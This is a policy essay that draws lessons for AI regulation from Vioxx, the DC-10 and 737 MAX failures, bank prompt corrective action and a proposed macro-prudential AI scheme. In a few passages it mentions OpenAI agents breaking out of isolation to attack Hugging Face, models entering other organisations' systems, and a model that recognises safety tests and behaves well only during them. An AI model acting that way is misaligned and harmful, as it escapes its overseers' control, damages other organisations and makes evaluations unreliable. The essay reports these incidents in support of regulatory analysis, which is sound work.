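The clearest lesson from Vioxx is that a regulator needs powers between asking a company to act and taking its product off the market. With only those two choices, it will tend to keep negotiating while the evidence is uncertain. An AI regulator should be able to order stronger filters, restricted access or a new test on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw a model. It should also check afterwards whether the measure has worked. For the Vioxx label, prescribing data would have shown this quickly.

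Makena and the overdue trials show the danger of allowing a release in exchange for a promise of later evidence. A drug company earns nothing from a new drug until the FDA approves it, so it has a strong reason to finish the early trials quickly. Once the drug is on sale, a confirmatory trial can only threaten its income. The 2022 reform lets the FDA require that the confirmatory trial start before approval, while the agency still has leverage. An AI law could do the same. A developer that planned to study, after release, how much its model helped novices would have to start the study before release and would face restrictions if it missed the deadlines.

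This would be harder to enforce in AI, where developers in the United States and Europe don't generally need a licence to release a model. From the first day, they are in the position of a drug company whose drug has already been approved. Requiring a licence would give regulators the leverage they lack. But even the priority review of Vioxx took six months, and a delay that long for every AI model would keep useful tools from many people, including those who defend computer systems.

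An AI regulator would also find it much harder to define what a developer has to prove. Drug trials measure outcomes that doctors agree on, such as heart attacks or births before a certain week. Weidinger and colleagues point out that general-purpose models have so many uses that it is hard to define what to measure. A test in which novices complete a harmless laboratory task resembles the early evidence for Makena, because it measures something that should predict the outcome people care about. The FDA could check the Makena prediction against the health of babies, but nobody can run a confirmatory trial for a biological weapon, so an AI regulator would have to act on the equivalent of early evidence indefinitely.

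Incident reports can fill only part of the gap, because some harms are hard to notice. A model breaking into another company's systems would stand out, as heart inflammation does in a teenager. But if a model made ordinary cyberattacks somewhat more common, the increase could go unnoticed among the attacks that would have happened anyway, just as heart attacks caused by Vioxx were hard to distinguish from other heart attacks.

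AI also changes much faster than medicines do. The chemical in Vioxx was the same in 2004 as in 1999, so evidence about it stayed relevant. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. Even the FDA's faster procedure would be too slow. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra only 210 days apart, and a procedure as long as Pepaxto's, begun on the day of the first release, would still have been running when the second came out. An order should therefore cover later models with the same capability and take effect while the developer appeals.

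An AI model can be easier to withdraw than a medicine. When the FDA withdrew Makena, some stock was already in circulation, while Anthropic could cut off every user of Fable 5 at once. That advantage disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, which, unlike leftover medicine, never run out or expire. The case for requiring drug-style proof in advance is therefore strongest for models whose weights a developer intends to publish.

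## Aviation: known hazards and delayed orders

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has powers that the medicines regulator lacked in the Vioxx case. It can order airlines to inspect a part, change a procedure or stop flying an aircraft, and in an emergency the order takes effect at once. Yet in two cases it left a known hazard in service, and people died. After a cargo door came off a DC-10 in 1972, the FAA accepted an informal promise from the manufacturer, and another door failure killed 346 people. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, the FAA issued a weak order, and a second MAX crashed. The two MAX crashes together also killed 346 people.

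### From certificate to directive

The manufacturer of a new airliner needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's finding that the design meets its safety rules. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it delegates much of the work. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the design on the FAA's behalf.

Once an aircraft is in service, airlines and manufacturers report failures to the FAA. If a report suggests a wider danger, FAA engineers estimate the risk using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), the FAA uses these estimates to decide whether an aircraft is unsafe and to choose the remedy.

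The remedy is usually an *airworthiness directive*, a public, legally binding order that gives owners a fixed time to correct a fault. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975), for example, covers every DC-10 and identifies the danger as a loss of cabin pressure if a badly secured cargo door opens in flight. A manufacturer can also send owners a *service bulletin* recommending a repair, but a bulletin alone doesn't require them to make it.

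The FAA declares a danger, chooses the mitigation and makes it compulsory in a single directive. This is efficient, but if the FAA decides against a directive, all three steps depend on the manufacturer and the airlines.

### The DC-10's cargo door

The DC-10's rear cargo door could look locked when its latches weren't fully engaged. If the door came off in flight, air rushed out of the hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin could push the floor down onto the aircraft's control cables.

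The FAA had an early warning about the DC-10's cargo doors. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that one blew off during certification tests in 1970 and that the agency ordered the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to correct the problem. On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door came off an American Airlines DC-10 at about 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. The cabin floor partly collapsed, but the pilots landed in Detroit and nobody died.

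The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order repairs, recommended two changes on 6 July. One would make it physically impossible to move the door's handle into the locked position unless the locking pins were engaged. The other would add vents between the cabin and the hold, so that losing the door would be less likely to make the cabin floor collapse.

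Staff at the FAA's western regional office had already started work on a directive. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) recounts that the head of the FAA then intervened and made what became known as a gentleman's agreement with the president of McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division. The company would handle the problem itself by sending service bulletins to DC-10 owners. *DC-10 Case* attributes the decision partly to the FAA's legal duty to promote the aviation industry as well as keep it safe. A public directive would have drawn attention to the fault and helped Lockheed, which sold a competing aircraft.

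About two weeks after the Windsor accident, Dan Applegate, an engineering manager at the door subcontractor Convair, wrote in a memo that he expected cargo doors to come open again in the following twenty years, usually destroying the aircraft. Convair did not send the warning to the FAA.

On 3 March 1974 the rear door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 came off shortly after take-off from Paris, and the crash killed everyone on board. Three days later, the FAA issued a directive. According to the NTSB's letter to the head of the FAA, *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974), this was the agency's first mandatory action on the door.

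The directive made three existing service bulletins compulsory. McDonnell Douglas had issued the first before the Windsor accident and the last on 3 July 1972, twenty months before the Paris crash. The FAA could therefore have ordered the same repairs in July 1972 without waiting for new engineering. The NTSB expected the repairs to reduce the risk substantially, so ordering them then might well have prevented the crash.

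The directive was still weaker than what the NTSB had recommended in 1972. It required a member of the flight crew to check each cargo door before every flight, but NTSB inspectors found the locking pins hard to see through the viewing window, even with a flashlight. Under the directive, a worker could also still close the door without locking it properly. Since October 1973, McDonnell Douglas had offered a redesigned mechanism that prevented this, and the NTSB urged the FAA to make it compulsory too.

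The first failure was that the head of the FAA chose not to declare the danger in a binding order, even though the agency's regional staff had recognised it. When the order finally came, it relied on people noticing a mistake that a better design could have prevented.

### The 737 MAX: what the certifiers missed

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like earlier 737s so that airlines could avoid expensive simulator training for pilots.

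MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down. Most pilots didn't know the system existed, because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's requests to leave it out of the flight manual and the training requirements.

In June 2016, a Boeing employee who did delegated work for the FAA asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague wrongly told him that MCAS would shut down immediately. The exchange appears in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation.

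The FAA was poorly placed to correct the mistake. Boeing changed MCAS during flight tests but did not send the FAA certification documents describing the change. According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. The agency first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the first crash.

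The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process (Insurance Journal, 2021). If so, enforcing the existing rules more strictly would not have been enough to catch the fault.

### From the first crash to the grounding

| Date | Evidence | The FAA's response |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air MAX crashes in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board | Analyses the crash with Boeing |
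| 7 November 2018 | Boeing's analysis shows that one faulty sensor can repeatedly force the nose down | Issues an emergency directive changing the instructions for pilots |
| 11 December 2018 | The FAA's own estimate predicts more than 15 further fatal crashes if nobody fixes MCAS | Lets the fleet keep flying and expects a software fix by July |
| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashes, killing all 157 people on board | Says on 11 and 12 March that it has no basis for grounding the fleet |
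| 13 March 2019 | Satellite data and a part from the wreckage link the two crashes | Grounds the fleet |

The FAA issued the November directive nine days after the first crash, declaring a danger much more quickly than it had with the DC-10. But it failed in its choice of mitigation. The directive told pilots to use an existing procedure for a *runaway stabiliser*, in which the horizontal part of the tail moves without the pilots commanding it.

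The directive did not mention MCAS because the FAA had deleted a reference to the system from the draft. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, later explained that an unfamiliar name could have confused pilots in an emergency. That is a reasonable argument about a cockpit checklist, but it doesn't explain why the FAA left pilots without separate training or an explanation of MCAS. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that a faulty sensor produced different warning signs from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which made the problem harder to diagnose. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive, following many requests for information.

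### The estimate of 15 more crashes

FAA engineers prepared their TARAM estimate on 3 December 2018, and a review board considered it eight days later. The engineers assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that one in 100 pilots would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. They predicted that, even with the emergency directive in force, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life, with more than 2,900 deaths. The House committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years, which works out at about one crash every two years, while Good Morning America gives it as about 45 years.

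If the number of crashes is proportional to the share of pilots who fail, the estimate implies about 1,500 mistaken activations:

1,500 activations × 0.01 = 15 crashes.

If one pilot in ten failed, the same 1,500 activations would cause 150 crashes. The predicted number of crashes therefore depends heavily on how pilots would react. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that a review by the inspector general found the FAA lacked quantified data on human behaviour.

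Boeing had some evidence of the hazard in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the episode in at least six internal documents but told the committee that it could find no record of sharing it with the FAA.

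The FAA's figures also allow a rough calculation of the risk in the months before the planned fix. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. A fleet of 387 aircraft, the number in service at the time of the second crash, would accumulate about 214 such years between the board meeting and the start of July. The chance of a crash in that period would be

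214 / 9,600 ≈ 2%.

A 2% risk over seven months might have seemed tolerable to officials who expected a quick repair, even though a prediction of 15 crashes sounds like an overwhelming case for grounding. If one pilot in ten failed, the risk would rise to about 20%, and keeping the fleet in the air would be very hard to defend. The FAA's figures implied only about a 1% chance of a crash within three months of the board meeting, but the second crash happened in that time. One crash can't prove that the estimate was wrong, but it makes the more pessimistic assumption about pilots look much more plausible.

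Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that the directive was an interim measure until Boeing changed the software, and that the FAA relied on pilots as part of the system. In February 2019, he and his colleagues told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

Dickson told Congress that in December 2018 the FAA "really didn't know" the root cause of the crash. But in later written answers, he said that the FAA knew a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, and that by the time of the November directive it had already decided MCAS needed a design change. The FAA therefore knew enough to require a permanent fix, but it let the fleet fly while Boeing developed one.

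It is unclear how many senior officials saw the estimate. Bahrami said he wasn't familiar with its details, and the FAA refused to tell the committee who else knew about it. The inspector general later recommended that the agency document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet, according to HSToday. Without a clear process, a review board could receive a prediction of 15 crashes and no senior official would have to explain why the aircraft was still flying.

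After the second crash, regulators in China, Australia, Britain and several other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did. The FAA said it was waiting for data, and early information suggested that MCAS might not have been involved. According to AVweb, the inspector general accepted this explanation and did not find that managers had overruled staff who wanted to ground the fleet. The FAA wanted evidence that the aircraft was unsafe before grounding it, while the other regulators acted as a precaution. The more harmful delay came earlier, between December and March, when the FAA had its own estimate and Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the fault.

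### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions address particular failures in the MAX case.

| Failure | Change in the law |
|---|---|
| Key FAA engineers didn't know that Boeing had changed MCAS | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command |
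| Boeing chose the employees who did the FAA's work | The FAA must approve new employees in these roles |
| Nobody had properly tested the assumptions about pilots | The FAA must check such assumptions before it delegates approval of a critical system |
| The risk estimate had a weak basis | The FAA had to commission an outside review of TARAM |

The outside review made 13 recommendations. It found weaknesses in training and expertise, according to FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*. The Columbian reports that the method gives very precise probabilities even when some inputs are subjective judgements.

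The FAA let the MAX fly again after 20 months. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency and its partners identified seven safety issues behind the two accidents, and Boeing submitted new software that used two flight control computers at the same time. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee alleged that, during this review, Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure. An assumption about that response time had undermined the 2018 estimate.

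The evidence since then is mixed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day. That was much faster than in 2019, although the damage was much easier to see. Later that year, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production ineffective. The audit covered production, so it doesn't show whether the new rules on certifying designs are working.

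Two incidents in 2023, in which smoke entered MAX aircraft after engine problems, offer a more direct comparison. The inspector general found that the FAA had followed its policy, but that pilots remained "vulnerable" until they had better guidance and Boeing's customers had a permanent fix, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. As in 2018, safety depended on pilots until a repair was available.

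### Company inspectors in aviation and AI

AI developers also rely on their own staff to decide whether a product is safe. The FAA set rules for the Boeing employees to whom it delegated authority, and it could revoke that authority. No regulator has that kind of control over the staff who test AI models. Brundage and colleagues cite the poor record of companies "checking their own homework" in other industries as a reason to give outside auditors deep access to AI developers.

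*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites aviation as an industry where mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports produce more reliable information than private incentives would. The MAX case suggests that this works only if auditors learn of later changes. An auditor who studied Boeing's original description of MCAS could have worked carefully and still missed the danger, because Boeing changed the system afterward. An AI developer should therefore have to report any change to a model, its tools or its safeguards that could affect an earlier test result, and someone outside the company should decide whether to repeat the test.

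The FAA's reliance on pilots also shows the risk of safeguards that depend on people. An AI developer may count on its staff to notice an alarm and stop an agent in time. OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of one such warning before the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator could require unannounced drills and accept the safeguard only if staff respond in time.

A developer that wants to keep a flawed model in use until a fix is ready should estimate the risk for that period and show how the estimate changes under worse assumptions. For the MAX, officials would have learned much more from a range of 2% to 20% than from a single prediction for the next 30 years. They would also have seen that the most useful next step was to test ordinary pilots in a simulator.

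The comparison is limited because the DC-10 and the MAX are notorious failures. They illustrate how the process can break, but two cases aren't enough to establish how often it does, and the inspector general notes that the FAA has historically maintained an excellent safety record.

Aviation risks are also easier to estimate than AI risks. The FAA knows how many aircraft are flying and can learn how often a sensor fails. Failures of an AI safeguard are harder to predict because someone who wants a model's help with a weapon may keep trying until a filter fails. An airliner crash is also impossible to miss, and flight recorders help investigators find the cause, while misuse of a model may leave no obvious trace.

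Finally, an aircraft cannot crash while it is grounded. Other countries could protect their airspace from the MAX without waiting for the FAA. A government can likewise block a hosted AI model within its borders, but the model can still cause harm from inside the developer's systems, as the Medicare breach showed.

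## Automatic triggers: banking's experience and a proposal for AI

In December 2018 the FAA had an estimate of 15 more fatal crashes, but no rule obliged anyone to act on it. A legislature can reduce this discretion by deciding in advance which response each measurement requires. American banking regulators have worked under such a law since the early 1990s. It gives them strict deadlines for dealing with failing banks, but in the financial crisis of 2008 the deadlines often began to run too late to prevent heavy losses.

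### Prompt corrective action

A bank's *capital* is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures deposits. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) looked at 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, the regulators' work neither increased capital nor fixed the underlying problem. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with banks. GAO thought they could and should have acted more strongly in 37 cases, and called for a "tripwire system" that would force them to respond to specific unsafe practices.

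Congress passed a law that December, but it tied the compulsory measures to capital. The law, known as *prompt corrective action*, sorts banks into five bands. The table gives two of the main ratios as they stood in 2011. The leverage ratio compares a bank's core capital with its total assets, and the risk-based ratio gives riskier assets more weight. A bank that falls short on either ratio drops to the lower band.

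| Band | Risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No payments to owners that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | The same |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days; limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches |
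| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | At least one stronger measure, such as selling shares, merging or dismissing executives; no executive bonuses without approval |
| Critically undercapitalised | A separate test: tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | | A receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless the regulator justifies another course |

The U.S. Code makes the last deadline hard to avoid. A regulator that wants to keep a critically undercapitalised bank open must explain in writing why that would work better than closing it, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, must agree. The exception expires after 90 days unless the regulator makes the case again. If the bank's average capital is still critically low in the quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the band, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The regulator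 can avoid this only if the bank meets several conditions, including positive net worth and falling bad loans, and the heads of both agencies certify that they don't expect it to fail.

Officials therefore keep some discretion, but delay no longer helps the bank. A critically undercapitalised bank loses its independence unless officials finish making the case for an exception, whereas Makena stayed on sale until the FDA had finished making the case for its withdrawal.

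### The rule in the financial crisis

Few banks failed in the decade before 2007, so the crisis was the law's first serious test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that fell into the three lowest bands between January 2006 and September 2010.

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
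| Dissolved with little or no loss to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Open and off both lists | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, and the median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without entering the three lowest bands, and their median loss was 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points of assets, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

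This comparison leaves out one of the law's possible benefits. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid the triggers, and a bank that survived for that reason wouldn't appear among the 569. Regulators also said the 90-day deadline helped them resist pressure to keep failing banks open and gave buyers time to inspect a bank, which raised their bids. But Congress wanted to prevent losses in the vast majority of failures, and the law didn't do that in the crisis.

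Capital was the wrong early warning because it falls only when a bank records its losses. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 million and capital of $6 million, and borrowers then stop repaying $5 million of its loans. Until the bank records the loss, its leverage ratio is 6% and it can still count as well capitalised. Once it records the loss, it has $1 million of capital and $95 million of assets, so its ratio is about 1% and it drops straight into the lowest band. Many real banks also skipped bands. Of the 270 that failed after entering the process, 108 had started it in one of the two lowest bands, and nearly half of the 270 had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less when they failed.

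Other indicators gave earlier warnings. At the end of 2007, bad loans and repossessed property made up 3.18% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1% at similar healthy banks. GAO combined several such indicators in a statistical model. For early 2008, the model estimated about a 20% chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without triggering the law, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

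The regulators had noticed many of these signs. Of 252 banks that failed from 2008 onwards, 82.5% had appeared on a watch list in the two years before failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action outside the automatic rule until their last 180 days. Officials often didn't act on early evidence when they had discretion, and the automatic rule that did force them to act relied on evidence that came too late.

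Congress had planned for an earlier trigger in a companion section of the 1991 law, which called for numerical standards for banks' loan quality and earnings. But in 1994 Congress gave regulators considerable flexibility over how and when to use that section, and GAO found that they made limited use of it. In 2011, 23 of the 29 experts GAO surveyed wanted to change prompt corrective action, and 26 of the 28 who answered a question about a trigger based on asset quality thought such a trigger would make the law more effective.

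An earlier trigger would also catch more healthy banks. If GAO's model was accurate, a rule that intervened whenever the estimated risk of failure reached 20% would restrict about four banks that would have survived the year for every one that failed. That would be far too many healthy banks to close, but restricting them might be acceptable if the rule only limited their growth.

### Silicon Valley Bank

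GAO reported in 2011 that banks hit by a sudden shortage of cash often failed before their capital fell far enough to trigger the law. This happened in March 2023 to Silicon Valley Bank, whose assets had grown from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. The bank had relied on large uninsured deposits and removed some of its protection against rising interest rates. When rates rose, its bonds lost market value, but accounting rules kept most of that loss out of its capital ratios, so the ratios still looked sound.

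On 8 March the bank announced that it was selling securities and planned to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March, too soon after the announcement for even a 90-day deadline to have helped.

Supervisors had known about many of the weaknesses. The Federal Reserve lists 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal demands that a bank fix a problem. Six of them, all dated 2 November 2021, concerned how the bank managed its access to cash. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed deficiencies in how it handled interest rate risk, but they issued no finding on them until November 2022. They planned to downgrade the bank's rating for this risk, but the bank failed before they finished, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*.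 An enforcement action begun in August 2022 was also incomplete, according to a news report, *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*.

The delay had several causes. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required this. The threshold for stricter supervision, $100 billion in assets, also contributed, because policymakers didn't want examiners to apply the stricter standards before a bank crossed it. Supervisors therefore had a reason to wait while Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size, and the Federal Reserve built the larger team it needed only after the bank crossed the threshold in February 2021.

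Suppose the law had frozen a bank's growth whenever a finding about its access to cash stayed open for six months. The freeze would have begun in May 2022, ten months before the failure. Most of the bank's growth had already happened by then, so it is unclear whether the freeze would have saved it. The rule would also give examiners a reason not to issue findings, much as Anthropic's old policy created pressure not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

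### When an automatic rule helps

An automatic rule takes effect late if the indicator that triggers it is slow. In the formula for setting an alert threshold, a slow indicator has the same effect as a longer gap between tests. An AI rule triggered by confirmed harm would have the same problem as the capital rule, because testers might have found the weakness months earlier.

The best argument for automatic rules is that officials decide what to do before they know which company will suffer. They don't have to reach a consensus while the company's lawyers dispute each piece of evidence, and companies can plan for the consequences. But a fixed trigger encourages companies to lower the measurement instead of reducing the danger. When Silicon Valley Bank's internal models showed too much risk, the bank changed some of the models' assumptions, which lowered the measured risk without fully addressing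 the actual risk.

Automatic rules therefore suit measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, with triggers that are hard to dispute. An AI regulator could suspend an agent's internet access as soon as the agent entered another organisation's systems without permission. It could require stronger filters when a developer missed a testing deadline or a test gave no usable result. An automatic rule is poorly suited to halting a company's training for months, because a false alarm would be expensive and the available measurements are disputed.

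Two features of the banking law would be worth copying for AI even where officials keep their discretion. One is the exception that expires unless someone justifies it again. The other is a mandatory review of the regulator's own work. When a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the responsible agency's inspector general generally has six months to report on what went wrong, including in the agency's supervision.

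### A banking-style buffer for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a more ambitious use of triggers. *Macro-prudential* rules deal with risks that build up across an industry, such as a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, which most laws barely regulate and which caused several of the incidents of 2026.

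The first layer of Mehta's system is for reporting. Developers and outside researchers would send their findings to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to expert groups with plans agreed in advance. The second layer borrows from Basel III, the international bank standards that followed the 2008 crisis. Just as those standards require a bank with riskier assets to hold more capital, Mehta's system would require more testing and tighter controls for a riskier AI model.

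Three measures determine how much. *Effective compute-at-risk* estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

compute-at-risk = C × A × R.

C is the computing power used in training. A is the model's autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry. R is the model's reach, meaning the share of systems and users it could affect, where 1 matches the most widely deployed model.

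*Cumulative red-team hours* measure how thoroughly people have tried to break the model:

weighted hours = the sum of h × ι × α for each group of testers.

Here h is the number of hours, ι (iota) is the group's independence and α (alpha) is its level of access. An hour counts in full only if the testers are fully independent and can examine the model's weights and internal workings.

The *alignment robustness score* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under hostile prompts and during long tasks. Mehta gives no formula for combining the individual results into this score.

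These measures look back over weeks to a few quarters and set the basic level of control. A company can't easily escape them by looking good on one day. But they would respond slowly to a sudden jump in ability, so Mehta adds triggers that tighten the controls as soon as a model crosses a preset dangerous-capability threshold. Banking's rule lacked a comparable trigger. Silicon Valley Bank failed its own tests of whether it could survive a cash shortage, and under a hybrid rule that failure could have brought restrictions while its capital still looked healthy.

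When the whole industry is advancing quickly, the clearinghouse would consider raising every company's requirements. This step is deliberately not automatic. The clearinghouse could choose the level itself but would have to explain its decision publicly by reference to a common index.

### A worked example

Mehta's appendix applies the measures to an invented model, Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside a large AI company. It trained on 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has broad access to tools, so its autonomy is 0.70. Its reach is only 0.15, though that is higher than for a fully isolated model because it can write to a system that feeds code into the company's products. Its compute-at-risk is

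3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵.

The company has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use, so the model's autonomy could be as high as 0.85. Its reach could be as high as 0.25. Mehta uses the upper ends of both ranges to discourage secrecy. This gives about 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the model in the top tier, starting at 5 × 10²⁵. Full disclosure about the tools might not be enough to move the model out of that tier. With autonomy fixed at 0.70 and reach still uncertain, the result would be 5.25 × 10²⁵, still above the threshold.

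The top tier requires 1,000 weighted hours of testing.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own red team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| A contracted outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Model X also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the 0.75 that the tier requires. The company must therefore isolate the model more strictly from the network, suspend its access to the code system until an independent audit, stop adding users or tools, and arrange an independent evaluation.

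Mehta calls the access weights placeholders and describes all the thresholds and tier boundaries as illustrative. The example also gives no derivation for the independence weights. If the independence weight for the company's own team were 0.65 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,008 hours and Model X would pass this requirement without more testing.

### Three objections

Developers will optimise the measures, which Mehta calls the most structurally important way the system could fail. Mehta points out that banks have done the same with their risk calculations. Basel responded by setting a floor, so a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the figure that a standard method gives, however favourable the bank's own model is. Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties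 for misreporting.

This is a good answer for compute-at-risk, provided the standard score decides the tier. A regulator that copied Basel's percentage would let the company reduce Model X's score from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to about 4.6 × 10²⁵, just below the top tier. The answer is much weaker for the other two measures. The company could make up its missing 412 weighted hours with about 1,370 more hours from its own red team, which ten people could complete in under four weeks. Mehta would discount hours spent repeating old attacks but doesn't specify how. A developer could also train a model on the robustness tests, or the model might recognise the tests and behave well only during them. Outside testers would need to keep the tests secret and replace them often.

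A company's score could improve without any effort on its part, because autonomy and reach are measured relative to the industry's most advanced systems. If a rival released a model twice as autonomous as any before it and the scale moved to match, Model X's upper estimate would drop to 3.2 × 10²⁵, well below the top tier. Mehta considers the relative scale a strength, but a fixed baseline, like the one in OpenAI's thresholds, would keep scores from shifting this way.

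The multiplication creates a different problem, because a powerful model in a sealed environment has a reach near zero and therefore a compute-at-risk near zero. Mehta would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed and set a small minimum reach for models above a certain capability level. The paper gives no figure for this minimum, but a small one would leave the sealed model below the top tier. A fully autonomous model trained on as much compute as Model X would need a minimum of about 0.17 to enter the top tier. That is higher than Mehta's central estimate of Model X's reach, and Model X has 400 users and a connection to the company's products.

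The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, so their reach would have seemed very small until they broke out, and recalculating it afterwards would have been too late. The immediate triggers could solve this problem if a test had already revealed the model's hacking ability. Otherwise, the regulator should score a model's reach as if its isolation had failed or someone had stolen its weights.

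The last objection is that no agency has the authority to run the system. Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export control office could receive the reports and its AI testing centre could evaluate them, but acknowledges that neither has a mandate to require reports or enforce the controls. Mehta therefore proposes a voluntary pilot that could later become law. This is a reasonable way to develop the measures, but it doesn't answer the objection, because during the pilot the company with Model X could decline to disconnect the model from its code system even after reading that it should.

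Mehta also considers the criticism that ratios and tiers could give false assurance by making guesses look rigorous, and replies that the measures are a starting point for a pilot to calibrate or disprove. Mehta plans exercises to compare how quickly people respond to a simulated incident with and without the system, but these would not test whether the scores identify dangerous models. To test that, companies could score the models they were using internally in early 2026, relying only on what they knew at the time. If the models that later broke into other organisations' systems did not stand out, a legislature would have no good reason to tie compulsory controls to the scores.
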